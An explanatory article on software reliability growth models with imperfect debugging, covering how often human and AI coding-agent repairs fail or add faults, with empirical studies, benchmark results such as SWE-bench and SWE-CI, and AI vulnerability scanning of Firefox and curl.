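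The same correction raises the estimate for Tandem from 10 to 28, and for the database program from 464 to 595. The maximum-likelihood fit to the control-system record gives 77 remaining faults instead of 209. The corrected figures are still unreliable, because each depends on a value of p − α that cannot be determined from the data.

The three records may also be unsuitable because they are described as counts of faults. A model with failed repairs needs a record of every failure, including repeated failures from the same fault. If the testers listed each fault only once, a fault that survived its repair would not appear again, and the record would contain no information about p.

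### Models that may still predict well

A defender of these models could reply that engineers mainly want to predict failures, which a model can do even if not every parameter can be identified. The shape of Li and Pham's curve seems useful. The AIC penalty counted seven parameters, though only five combinations of them affect the curve. With a penalty for five, their model would have had the best score on two of the three records instead of one.

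They also tested their model's predictions by fitting each model to the first 80% of the control-system record and predicting the rest. Their model's squared errors added up to 533, compared with 2,774 for the next best model and 67,713 for Goel and Okumoto's. But testers found only six more faults in that final stretch, and a forecast of no further faults would have given a total of 177.

For Tandem, Li and Pham held out the last two weeks, when testers found no faults, so a forecast of zero would have been perfect. For the database program, they held out a single week with three new faults. Their model's forecast for that week was off by about half a fault, which was better than a forecast of zero. The held-out periods are too short and contain too few faults to show much about any of the twelve models.

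Qiu and Song ran a harder test, in which they fitted the models to the first 70% of the record of 136 failures and predicted the remaining 30%. Their model's average error was 2.4 failures, compared with 13.3 for the best of six others. The advantage is large, but it comes from one program, and their model assumes that the engineer already knows when testing conditions changed.

Better predictions still cannot help to estimate α, because every row of the table above gives the same predictions. This is no obstacle for a manager who only wants to know how many failures to expect next month, but it matters if the manager wants to know how many faults remain or whether the programmers' repairs are adding new ones.

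### Newer models

Qiu and Song's model separates fault detection from fault correction. Some faults take almost no time to repair and others wait in a queue, and the rates of both detection and correction can change at a known time. For the command and control system, they estimated 138 initial faults and an α of 0.01.

In Qiu and Song's formula, the initial number of faults A, the introduction rate α and the two detection rates b₁ and b₂ appear only as A/(1 − α), b₁(1 − α) and b₂(1 − α). About 70 initial faults and an α of 0.5 would therefore give the same curve, with detection rates roughly twice as high. Qiu and Song also removed parts of the model one at a time to see how much each contributed, but they never removed only the added faults. If they had set α to zero and refitted the other parameters, the fit would have been exactly as good.

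Jasim, Alsaedi and colleagues (2026), in *A Non-Homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model with Imperfect Debugging*, combined a neural network with crow optimisation to try to improve the search for parameter values. In crow optimisation, many trial solutions move towards the best values that other trials have found. In their published curve, the introduction rate, p, appears only in the product q(1 − p), where q is the initial efficiency of correction. An efficiency of 0.72 with no added faults therefore gives the same curve as an efficiency of 0.9 with an introduction rate of 0.2. A better search can find the best value of the product but not the separate values of p and q.

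Some models give a unique estimate because of the formula the modeller chose. In *A Software Reliability Model Using Fault Removal Efficiency*, Haque and Ahmad fitted the Tandem record and estimated that programmers removed 1.069 faults for each one they detected. Li and Pham's estimates for the same record imply a net removal of 0.31. Haque and Ahmad use one constant for both the final detection rate and the speed of learning, so a higher detection rate cannot offset a lower removal rate in their model.

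With their estimates, the formula also gives 14 failures before testing has started, when it should give none. Tandem's testers found 16 faults in the first week, so a curve that starts above zero fits well, and the formula produces one only if the removal rate is above 1. The estimate of 1.069 therefore reflects the many faults found in the first week more than the quality of repairs.

Pradhan, Kumar and Kumar (2025), in *Multi release software reliability modelling incorporating fault generation in detection process*, had better data, with separate weekly counts of detected and corrected faults. In one project, a team detected 144 faults in 17 weeks and corrected 143. Pradhan and colleagues fitted three earlier models by Li and Pham to both counts for comparison:

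| Estimated initial faults | α | Total faults detected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.082 | 139 |
| 139 | 0.001 | 139 |
| 16 | 0.886 | 139 |

The models give the same total number of faults but almost completely different splits between original faults and faults added by repairs. Correction counts do not show which split is right, because in these models the number of added faults depends on the number detected, and correction counts only measure how far repairs lag behind detection.

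Pradhan and colleagues' own model gave an α of 0.967 for this project and 1.011 for another. Taken literally, these values would mean that repairs were adding about as many faults as they removed. But the model multiplies two stocks of faults, L left over from the previous release and q in the new code:

dm/dt = b(t) × (L − m) × (q + αm − m).

The equation subtracts every detected fault from both stocks. The new code starts with an estimated 5.6 faults (q), so unless α is close to 1, the second bracket soon reaches zero and detection stops. Any α below 0.96 would have stopped detection before the 144th fault. The high estimate of α therefore follows from the equation and does not necessarily mean that the repairs were bad.

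Other recent models let the fault content grow with time. Liao, Chiang and Liao (2025), in *Imperfect Debugging Software Reliability Model with Exponential and Linear Characteristics*, combine exponential and linear growth with varying detection rates, and report more accurate predictions than existing models. Growth of this kind can leave a trace in the failure curve if the detection rate is constant. If the detection rate can take any form, it need not leave one. For any failure curve m(t), and any fault content a(t) that stays above it, the detection rate

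b(t) = m′(t)/(a(t) − m(t))

reproduces the curve exactly when every repair removes its fault.

The usual program starts with 100 faults and has a constant detection rate of 0.05 per day and perfect repair. A second program that also starts with 100 faults but gains half a fault per day has the same failure curve if its detection rate falls from 0.05 to 0.012 by day 50 and 0.0007 by day 100. On day 100, the first program has 0.7 faults left and the second has 51. Whether an engineer can tell from failure data that faults are being added therefore depends on what the engineer knows about the detection rate.

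### Data that would help

Longer testing does not remove these difficulties, and even identifiable parameters can be estimated only to a limited precision. Nayak, Bose and Kundu (2008) proved in *On inconsistency of estimators of parameters of non-homogeneous Poisson process models* that in finite-failure Poisson models the estimates do not converge on the true values however long testing lasts, because the program eventually stops failing and so provides no new information. If the expected total number of failures in Goel and Okumoto's model is 100, the actual total has a standard deviation of 10, so an estimate of the expected total based on the actual one stays uncertain by about that much.

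Delaying repairs can help show whether they add faults. Suppose testers examine the usual program for 20 days without repairing anything, counting each fault only once. On average, they find 63 faults and leave 37 undetected. The programmers then repair all 63 at once. If the repairs add no faults, testers should find about 14 new faults in the next ten days. If α is 0.5, the repairs add 32 faults, and testers should find about 27. A sudden rise after a batch of repairs is difficult to explain by a different initial number of faults, because repairs do not change that number.

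For a single program this works only when α is large. At α = 0.14, testers would expect 18 new faults instead of 14, a difference within ordinary variation. It also requires testers to work the same way before and after the repairs.

Some teams already repair in batches. In *Software Reliability Modeling with Periodic Debugging Schedule*, Das, Dewanji and colleagues (2013) studied programs in which programmers correct errors only at set times. A fault can then cause several failures before it is repaired, and if testers record them all, they can directly estimate how often that fault causes failures. A related paper, *Software reliability modeling based on NHPP for error occurrence in each fault*, models these repeated failures and examines how well they can be used to estimate the initial number of faults. Better estimates of that number and of the detection rate would narrow the range of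 α values that fit the data.

Repeated runs of the same project would show how failure counts vary as well as their average. In *Mixture models for reliability of software with imperfect debugging*, Fakhre-Zakeri and Slud (1995) examined a model in which faults have different rates and each detected fault may be replaced with a new one. They proved that the full probability distribution of the failure counts determines the chance of replacement, the initial number of faults and the distribution of their rates. The average failure count over time is generally not enough to determine all three unless the engineer already knows the chance of replacement. It is enough for some families of fault rates, but the results then depend on choosing the right family.

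Kremer's model can be used to estimate how many runs this would take. In the earlier example, which averaged 143 failures, the standard deviation was 7.8 when three repairs in ten failed and none added a fault, and 10.9 when one in ten added a fault. Telling these cases apart with reasonable confidence would take about 30 complete debugging runs of the same program, which few companies would do. Programmers would have to make new repairs in each run, because runs that reused the first run's corrections would not measure how much the outcome of repair varies.

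*Testing for Imperfect Debugging in Software Reliability* (Slud, 1997) develops a test of perfect against imperfect repair that uses a large sample of failures from one program. Under some important models, including Jelinski and Moranda's, the test statistic degenerates in large samples, so the usual method of judging its significance does not work. This is consistent with the redundancy in the average curve, where a change in α looks like a change in a and b if all faults have equal rates. Slud still found such statistics useful for detecting when a simple model is inadequate.

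Other tests check the fit of a whole model. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) includes tests for Jelinski and Moranda's model and for Littlewood's, in which the reductions in the failure rate become smaller instead of staying fixed. The simulations use an imaginary program of 10,000 lines with 1,000 faults. If failure data from a real program failed the test for Jelinski and Moranda's model, harmful repairs could be the reason, but so could unequal fault rates.

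The most direct solution is to run failing inputs on earlier versions, as described above, and record which change to the code added each fault. Reports reopened because the original fault is still there give a separate estimate of p.

Dividing the number of added faults found so far by the number of repairs would make α too low, because recent repairs have had little time to cause failures. If testers find each fault at the rate b, they will have found a fault of age s with probability 1 − e^(−bs). A better estimate is

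α ≈ (added faults found so far) / (sum of 1 − e^(−bs) over all repairs),

where s is the time since each repair. Suppose programmers make 100 repairs spread evenly over 100 days, and testers trace 24 faults back to them. With b at 0.05 per day, the sum is 80, so α is about 0.30 instead of 0.24. Faults that rarely cause failures would still be missing from the count, so even this estimate is likely to be too low.

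## How often human repairs add faults

Researchers have examined records of individual repairs since the 1970s. Their estimates of the share of bad repairs vary from about 2% to 45%, largely because different researchers count different things.

### What counts as a bad repair

Suppose a team makes 100 repairs. Ten leave their fault in place, so p is 0.9. Six add one new fault each and two add three each, for a total of 12 new faults, so α is 0.12. Three of these eight repairs also leave the original fault in place, so 15 repairs are bad in total. A researcher could truthfully report 8%, 10%, 12% or 15% for this team, but only p and α together give the net number of faults removed per repair, 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78.

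Many studies report only the total share of bad repairs, written u here. This share still limits p − α. If each bad repair either leaves its fault in place or adds one new fault, but not both, p − α is 1 − u. If every bad repair does both, p − α is 1 − 2u. In the example, the range is 0.70 to 0.85. The true value can fall below this range only if bad repairs often add several faults.

### Early records

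In *Software Errors and Complexity*, Basili and Perricone (1982) studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. Over 33 months, programmers filled in a form for each change, and one category covered errors caused by an earlier bad fix. This category held 2% of the errors at first and 6%, or about 13 of 215, after a review of the forms. Basili and Perricone suggest that programmers had missed the connection because the earlier fix was several months old or someone else had made it. Other studies that rely on developers to report bad fixes could undercount them for the same reason.

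The 6% is a share of errors, not of repairs. But if programmers corrected each of the 215 errors once, the 13 new errors come to about 0.06 per correction. Some miscorrections may only have left the old error in place, so the number of added faults found per repair was probably a little lower.

Levendel's *Reliability Analysis of Large Software Development* (1990) came from Bell Labs and dealt with telephone switching software. It is one of the sources that Gokhale and colleagues cite for the suggestion that most faults customers meet came from repairs made during testing. That sounds as if repairs were doing nearly as much harm as good, but a modest α is enough. In Ohba and Chou's model the original faults decline as e^(−bt) and all faults together as e^(−(1−α)bt), so the share of remaining faults that are original is

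e^(−αbt).

When about one repair in seven adds a fault (α = 0.14), the usual program reaches its 95% reliability target on day 106. At that point, 52% of the remaining faults come from repairs.

The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a writer on software quality, that roughly 7% of repairs add a new fault. The figure has passed 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs. These percentages count repairs that add at least one fault, so α would be at least as high.

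### Tracing faults to earlier changes

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, automated the search for the change that introduced each fault. Their method finds fixes by looking for bug report numbers in the messages that programmers write when they change code. For each line that a fix altered or deleted, it then looks up the last earlier change to that line. The method discards most changes made after the bug was reported, since they cannot have caused it, but keeps those that were themselves attempted fixes or that have a link to another bug.

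In their example, a fix alters three lines that programmers had last changed in February, May and June 2003. The bug was reported in April, before the May and June changes, so the suspected cause is the February line, which divides by zero.

Śliwerski and colleagues applied the method to the histories of Eclipse and Mozilla up to January 2005, which held about 79,000 and 110,000 sets of changes. In Eclipse, 23.7% of fixes later needed a fix themselves, compared with 8.1% of other changes. In Mozilla, the figures were 45.2% and 38.1%. Larger fixes seemed riskier. In Eclipse, fixes that led to another fix touched 3.8 files on average, while the rest touched 2.1.

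A fix counts as bad here if a later fix altered lines it had changed. This includes fixes that failed, fixes that added a fault, and some that did no harm, because the last change to a line may only have renamed a variable. The method misses other bad fixes when the later fix only adds lines, because there is no old line to trace. Śliwerski and colleagues could also link only about half of the fixed bugs in each project to a change.

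Rodríguez-Pérez, Serebrenik and colleagues checked four versions of the method against bugs whose origins they had established by hand. The F-score, which is 1 for a method that finds every change that introduced a bug and flags no others, ranged from 0.44 to 0.77. True positives never exceeded 63%. Some bugs were not introduced by any change to the source code, so the method had no correct change to find. Mozilla's 45% is therefore a poor estimate of either 1 − p or α. The figure for Mozilla's other changes is almost as high, so much of the 45% may reflect how often programmers there rewrote the same lines.

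Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, 2019) studied regressions, in which a feature that used to work stops working. They identified the changes that introduced them mainly from what people wrote in bug reports, looking for phrases such as "first bad commit", and used automatic tracing only to fill gaps. Of the 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (3.9%) introduced another one in the collection. This figure counts only added faults, but it leaves out any that nobody reported as a regression. The records were also incomplete, with both an introducing and a fixing change on record for only 1,128 of the 1,579 bugs.

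These repairs can form chains like those in Kremer's model. One graphics bug led to a second and then a third, and the whole episode took 290 days. The developer responsible wrote about wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Bugs in these chains took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones.

### Fixes in large operating systems

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. According to the summary in *Incorrect bug fixes*, almost half of the mistakes could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. The percentages include both fixes that failed to remove the original bug and fixes that added new ones.

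For concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run, 39% of fixes were incorrect. Bai, She and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *SoK*, their study of the Linux kernel. In that study, 44.7% of concurrency bugs had no test that reproduced the failure, compared with 22.4% of other bugs. A programmer who cannot reproduce a failure cannot easily check that a fix has removed it. Unfamiliarity with the code may also matter. In Yin and colleagues' sample, developers who had never worked on the files concerned wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

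Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 fixed bugs from syzbot, Google's automatic testing system for the kernel. At least 4.1% of the fixes repaired another fix in the collection, and at least 2.1% later needed repair. The two figures can differ because one bad fix may need several follow-ups. In one case, a programmer stopped the kernel from discarding an object too early but wrote the new code as if the object always existed, which was not true for some network connections.

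These rates are much lower than those Yin and colleagues reported because a bad fix counts only if its correction also fixed a syzbot bug. The collection leaves out any bad fix whose consequences only users noticed.

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which studied programs that use deep-learning libraries, reports the highest rate of added faults. In a random sample, 29% of fixes introduced at least one new bug, most often one that crashed the program. The published percentages match a count of 29 such fixes, which suggests a sample of about 100, so the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 38%. The most common cause of the new bugs was a change in a library's interface between versions, which happens less often in more stable software.

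### Security patches

Security fixes are easier to follow because public databases of vulnerabilities often list the patches for each one. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, found 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches in the US National Vulnerability Database, of which 1,646 had more than one patch. Most of these had several patches for reasons other than a mistake, often because developers had to patch several versions of a program separately. But in 641 cases (2.6% of all the vulnerabilities) the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 (0.5%) it introduced a new bug.

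*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that 12% of security fixes were bad, with about 7% incomplete and 5% introducing new errors. This is one of the few estimates that separate failed fixes from harmful ones. Both rates are probably far too low because, as the paper notes, database entries tend to omit later corrections. For the earlier estimate, researchers also searched the projects' own histories for follow-up patches, then checked 50 vulnerabilities by hand and scaled up the result.

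Liu and colleagues searched 17 databases and mailing lists for bad security fixes in the Linux kernel. They found 26, of which 11 were incomplete and 15 were either incorrect or added a fault. These cases cannot be used to calculate a rate, but they do show how the mistakes happened. In one case, a developer removed a check that was crashing the system, which created a new vulnerability by allowing the kernel to free the same memory twice. In another, a developer corrected a flaw in several file systems but missed it in one more.

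Whether that last fix failed depends on what counts as one fault. If the flaw counts as a single fault across all the file systems, the fix did not remove it. If it counts as a separate fault in each file system, the fix removed several faults and missed another, and p is unaffected.

An incomplete fix can also remove most of the danger. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux patch that rejected numbers above a maximum, but the program could read some very large numbers as negative and let them through. A second patch fixed this 18 days later. Like the refined corrections in the Boeing experiments, the first patch probably made the fault cause failures less often, whereas the growth models treat a failed repair as if it had changed nothing.

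### What fault removal efficiency measures

Li and Pham quoted fault removal efficiencies of 15% to 55%. If these percentages were success rates, 45% to 85% of repairs would fail. Yin and colleagues found that only 15% to 24% of repairs were bad, including those that added faults.

That supports the other reading, in which each percentage is the share of faults that a stage of testing finds and removes. Levendel called test coverage a measure of "defect removal effectiveness". This fits that reading because coverage affects how many faults testers find but not whether programmers correct them properly.

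Haque and Ahmad's ratio of corrected to detected faults is a different measure. It counts a fault as corrected once programmers have dealt with it, so it mainly reflects the size of the backlog. In the project with 144 detected and 143 corrected faults, the ratio is 99%.

Confusing these measures has a large effect on forecasts. When α is 0.1 and p is 0.85, the forecast is 1.3 failures per initial fault. Mistakenly using 0.4 for p, from Li and Pham's range, would raise the forecast to 3.3.

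### How far ordinary repair is from the threshold

The table converts the studies that report a total share of bad repairs, using the limits 1 − 2u and 1 − u.

| Repairs | Share that were bad | Net removal, p − α | Failures per initial fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems, lowest rate (Yin and colleagues) | 14.8% | 0.70 to 0.85 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Operating systems, highest rate (Yin and colleagues) | 24.4% | 0.51 to 0.76 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
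| Concurrency bugs (Yin and colleagues) | 39% | 0.22 to 0.61 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| Eclipse (Śliwerski and colleagues) | 23.7% | 0.53 to 0.76 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Mozilla (Śliwerski and colleagues) | 45.2% | 0.10 to 0.55 | 1.8 to 10 |

Among security fixes, 7% were incomplete and 5% added an error, which gives a single estimate for p − α of about 0.88 if each harmful fix adds one fault. Only the pessimistic estimate for Mozilla comes close to the threshold, and it assumes that every suspect fix was incomplete and also added a fault.

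All these rates leave out added faults that nobody had found when the researchers collected their data. Most of the bad security fixes in Liu and colleagues' collection were found within 50 to 200 days, but one, a typing error that left a piece of memory uninitialised, lasted 1,564 days. Jenny Guanni Qu, who analysed 125,183 Linux kernel bugs, expects some bugs now in the kernel to stay hidden for years, according to PC Gamer's *Linux researcher and developer says there are bugs in your kernel*.

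Suppose that, at Yin and colleagues' highest rate, half of the bad fixes left the fault in place and half added a new one. Then p is 0.88 and α is 0.12. If three out of four added faults were still hidden, the true α would be 0.49 and p − α would fall to 0.39, which gives 2.6 failures per initial fault. About six out of seven added faults would have to be hidden to reach the threshold.

The margin is much smaller for concurrency bugs. With the same split, three hidden faults out of four would reduce p − α to 0.02. But a bad fix for a concurrency bug doesn't necessarily add another one, so later repairs in the same family of faults would go better on average.

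Some added faults will never cause a failure while the program is in use. They increase the number of remaining faults but cannot prolong the series of failures. They can still matter for security, because attackers search for faults that ordinary users would never trigger.

### Faults from new features

In Śliwerski and colleagues' data, 57% of the changes that later needed fixing in Eclipse, and 47% of those in Mozilla, were new features or other changes that did not fix a bug. The rest were themselves bug fixes.

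Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, counted changes of all kinds to the Firefox browser from May 2019 to January 2025. Of 97,347 changes, 11,910 (12.2%) introduced at least one bug. The count did not depend on automatic tracing, because Firefox's developers record which changes introduced bugs. Su and colleagues call the figure conservative, since some bugs go undetected and developers do not link every bug to its cause.

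One of these changes repaired the page that lists saved passwords, but the page then opened in the wrong window if the user came from a pop-up. Another added a new feature, a button for showing or hiding a password. It led to two separate bug reports because some screens already had such a control. Counting harmful changes therefore understates the number of added faults, since one change can add more than one.

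Firefox received about 47 changes a day over this period, and almost six of them introduced a bug. If such bugs took an average of 200 days to find and fix, Firefox would contain about 1,150 of them at any time, however good the repairs were. The 12.2% gives neither α nor the time-driven rate γ, because it mixes repairs with new development.

The two sources of faults also interact. Suppose new features add n faults per day and the number of remaining faults has become steady. Repairs must then remove n faults per day on balance, and each removes p − α, so the program fails

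n/(p − α)

times per day. With four new faults a day and p − α at 0.75, that is 5.3 failures. Raising p − α to 0.9 would lower it to 4.4, while halving the faults in new code would lower it to 2.7.

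## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that repair code

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a program, editing its files and running its tests. It may remove the intended fault (p) more or less often than a human programmer, add more or fewer new faults (α), and find faults faster (b). Researchers know much more about p than α, because benchmarks for coding agents mostly count solved tasks.

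### Passing the failing test

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, uses problems reported in 12 popular Python projects. An agent's fix counts as correct if the tests that showed the problem now pass and certain tests that passed before still do. The second condition catches an added fault only if one of those tests checks the affected behaviour. In the billing program, an agent could replace zero days with one. The test that used to crash would pass, and nobody would notice the overcharge unless another test checked the amount.

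A high score therefore does not rule out a high α. Suppose a new agent changes more code in each repair, which raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 but also raises α from 0.1 to 0.4. If the tests miss the new faults, the agent's score rises by 50%, while the net removal, p − α, stays at 0.5.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines fixes from three coding agents. The benchmark counted 7.8% of all the fixes as correct even though they failed the developers' own test suite. Among fixes that passed the benchmark, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix, and 28.6% of those, or about 8% of all passing fixes, were certainly wrong. More than a quarter of the differences arose because the agent changed more behaviour than the developers did, which can add a fault. But a wrong fix may instead have left the original fault in place, so these percentages do not give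 α.

*TDAD* (2026) notes that SWE-bench runs tests for broken behaviour but leaves the results out of its rankings. The paper also cites a study of 33,000 changes that agents submitted to GitHub projects. Broken behaviour and failed automatic checks were among the most common reasons for rejection, so some harmful fixes never reach users.

### Fixes that break earlier work

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that comes closer to measuring α. The benchmark has 100 sequences of three tasks, built from the histories of 50 Python projects. In one setting, the agent starts each later task from the developers' code, which passes all the tests for earlier tasks. If one of those tests then fails, the agent's change must have broken it. The table shows results for five coding systems using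 GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Coding system | Later tasks solved | Solved with earlier tests still passing | Share of solutions that broke an earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 56.0% | 44.5% | 21% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 54.5% | 42.0% | 23% |
| SE-Agent | 55.0% | 41.5% | 25% |
| Claude Code | 55.0% | 41.0% | 25% |
| Agentless | 31.0% | 20.5% | 34% |

With a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share was 23% to 31% for every system except Agentless, which solved only 11% of the tasks.

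The last column leaves out damage from attempts that did not solve the task, which make up 45% of Claude Code's attempts. If these failed attempts did damage as often as the successful ones, and each harmful change added one fault, α would be about 0.25. With p at 0.55, p − α would be 0.30, which means 3.4 failures per initial fault. p − α would be 0.41 if none of the failed attempts did damage, and slightly below zero if all of them did.

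A team could do much better with the same agent if it had a reliable test for each task and discarded every attempt that failed. All the fixes it accepted would then work, so p would be 1. With α still about 0.25, p − α would be about 0.75. Both parameters therefore depend on how the team checks repairs as well as on the agent.

These are rough figures, partly because only 30% of the tasks were bug fixes. The agents also could not see the tests for earlier tasks. In a real project many of those tests would be in the test suite, where an agent could run them and correct its mistakes. But the tests covered only some of each program's behaviour, so the agents may have done more damage than the tests detected. The benchmark also cannot show whether agents do more harm than human programmers, because Pan and colleagues kept only sequences in which the developers' own changes broke nothing except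 behaviour they meant to change.

In a second setting, each agent built on its own earlier changes. In 68% of cases, the code it started from already failed tests for earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with all the tests passing. One agent split a text into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in its next task and failed that too. But nobody had told the agents about the earlier failures, so the 1.9% is a poor measure of how well they would have repaired them if told.

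When the inherited code passed its earlier tests, agents succeeded about as often with their own code (57%) as with the developers' code (54%). One or two rounds of AI changes therefore did not seem to make the next change riskier, as long as the earlier changes had worked.

### Longer sequences of changes

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks of up to 20 rounds each. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent changed the code to meet them. A test that broke in one round could therefore lead to a repair in the next, much as a failure leads to a repair in a growth model.

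Most models broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. If every task had lasted 20 rounds with the same risk in each, a model that avoided breaking a test in half of its tasks would have broken one in 3.4% of rounds, and a model that avoided it in a quarter would have done so in 6.7%. Shorter tasks would imply higher rates. These rates are not values of α, because a round can contain several repairs and one added fault can break many tests.

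For 12 of the 20 models, such damage became more frequent in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents had dealt with the easy requirements first and were using trial and error on the hard ones. The other eight models showed no such increase, so this is weak evidence that α rises as agents keep changing a program. Newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same company, so the results may already understate how well the best current agents perform.

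*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend them in several stages. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the new tests at 28.1% of the stages, but passed both these and the tests from earlier stages at only 14.8%. The gap overstates how often the model broke working code, because a requirement it missed at one stage can count against it again at later stages.

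Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 human projects. They measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complex functions. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' programs and 53% of the human ones. If eroded code is harder to repair safely, α could rise over time, the opposite of the learning that Hou and colleagues assumed. Prompting GPT 5.5 to write cleaner code reduced erosion by more than half, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

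### Revision with nothing to repair

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of code in which tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to improve each one ten times in a row. Separate sequences of prompts asked for efficiency, new features, better security or general improvement, and nobody corrected the code between rounds.

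The average number of vulnerabilities per version rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. The 400 revisions produced 387 distinct vulnerabilities, or about one each. Requests for new features produced the most, at 1.6 per revision, and requests for better security the fewest, at 0.4. Even when asked to improve security, the model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own faulty versions.

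The code had no known vulnerabilities at the start, so the experiment cannot measure how well the model removes existing faults. Its revisions also followed a schedule instead of responding to failures, so the result is closer to the time-driven introduction rate γ than to α. The experiment did not compare the model with human revisers, and current agents are much more capable and can run tests. But it does show that unnecessary revisions of working code can add faults when there are none to remove, a risk that the repair models leave out.

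### Can AI find every vulnerability?

AI has already helped developers find some kinds of fault much faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes two rounds of work on the Firefox browser with models from the AI company Anthropic. The first led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. In the second, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities, which developers fixed in Firefox 150. According to LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla had found no type of vulnerability that people could find but the model could not.

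The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Although a program contains finitely many faults at any moment, developers can eliminate them all only if they remove faults faster than new code and repairs add them, and Su and colleagues counted almost six changes a day that introduced a bug in Firefox. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's warning that more AI in development could make bugs more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

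The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how hard it is to tell when a search for vulnerabilities is complete. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that Mythos had found one vulnerability. More researchers then began to look, and a later release listed 18, the most ever for curl, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells a competing scanner. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more and that OpenAI's scanner also listed none. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how AISLE's system had produced 29 reports by the next day, which led to six confirmed vulnerabilities.

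An empty list may therefore mean only that one scanner has reached its limit, much as a failure curve can level off when tests stop reaching new code. By October, Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, saw no end to the reports and did not expect them to decrease for several months. This was a statement about workload and does not show that curl was gaining vulnerabilities, because better scanners could also produce many reports about old ones.

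In November, an Anthropic scanner sent curl another 45 reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The change suggested in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The maintainers rated all five vulnerabilities as low severity, which is some evidence that the scanner was running out of serious ones to find, although curl had also been raising its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

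Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. The harmful suggestion cannot be used to estimate α, because not every report came with a patch and the maintainers rejected that one. Curl's maintainers already try to establish when each vulnerability entered the code. If they also recorded whether the change that introduced it was a repair, and whether an AI wrote that change, they could estimate α separately for human and AI repairs.

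### Tests, reviews and proofs

AI can also lower α by helping to stop harmful fixes before anyone accepts them. An agent can write a test for each repaired failure, so that later repairs cannot bring the failure back unnoticed, and other agents can review changes. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists AI reviewers among the tools that curl uses.

The benefit depends on how many harmful fixes these checks catch. Suppose a share h of proposed fixes would each add a fault, and the checks reject a share c of those and none of the others. If the agent tries again after each rejection, the harmful share of accepted fixes is

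h(1 − c)/(1 − hc).

If h is 0.25, roughly the share in Pan and colleagues' experiment, checks that catch 80% of harmful fixes reduce it to 0.06. The checks work less well if the same misunderstanding affects both the fix and the test. For example, an agent might write a fix that wrongly charges same-day customers for a full day, and a test that passes only if they are overcharged.

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody would think to test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

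The proofs cover 239 small test programs that pass inputs to the libraries. They show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code) on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs apply to a model of one type of processor running a single sequence of instructions with a fixed amount of memory. They do not cover concurrency bugs or library code that the test programs never call.

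These proofs also do not show that a library gives the right answers. In the billing program, a proof of this kind would rule out the division by zero but not the overcharge. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof covers only the model and the requirements someone has written down. They argue that choosing those requirements becomes the hard part as proofs become easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about such proofs but stresses that verified systems can still have bugs.

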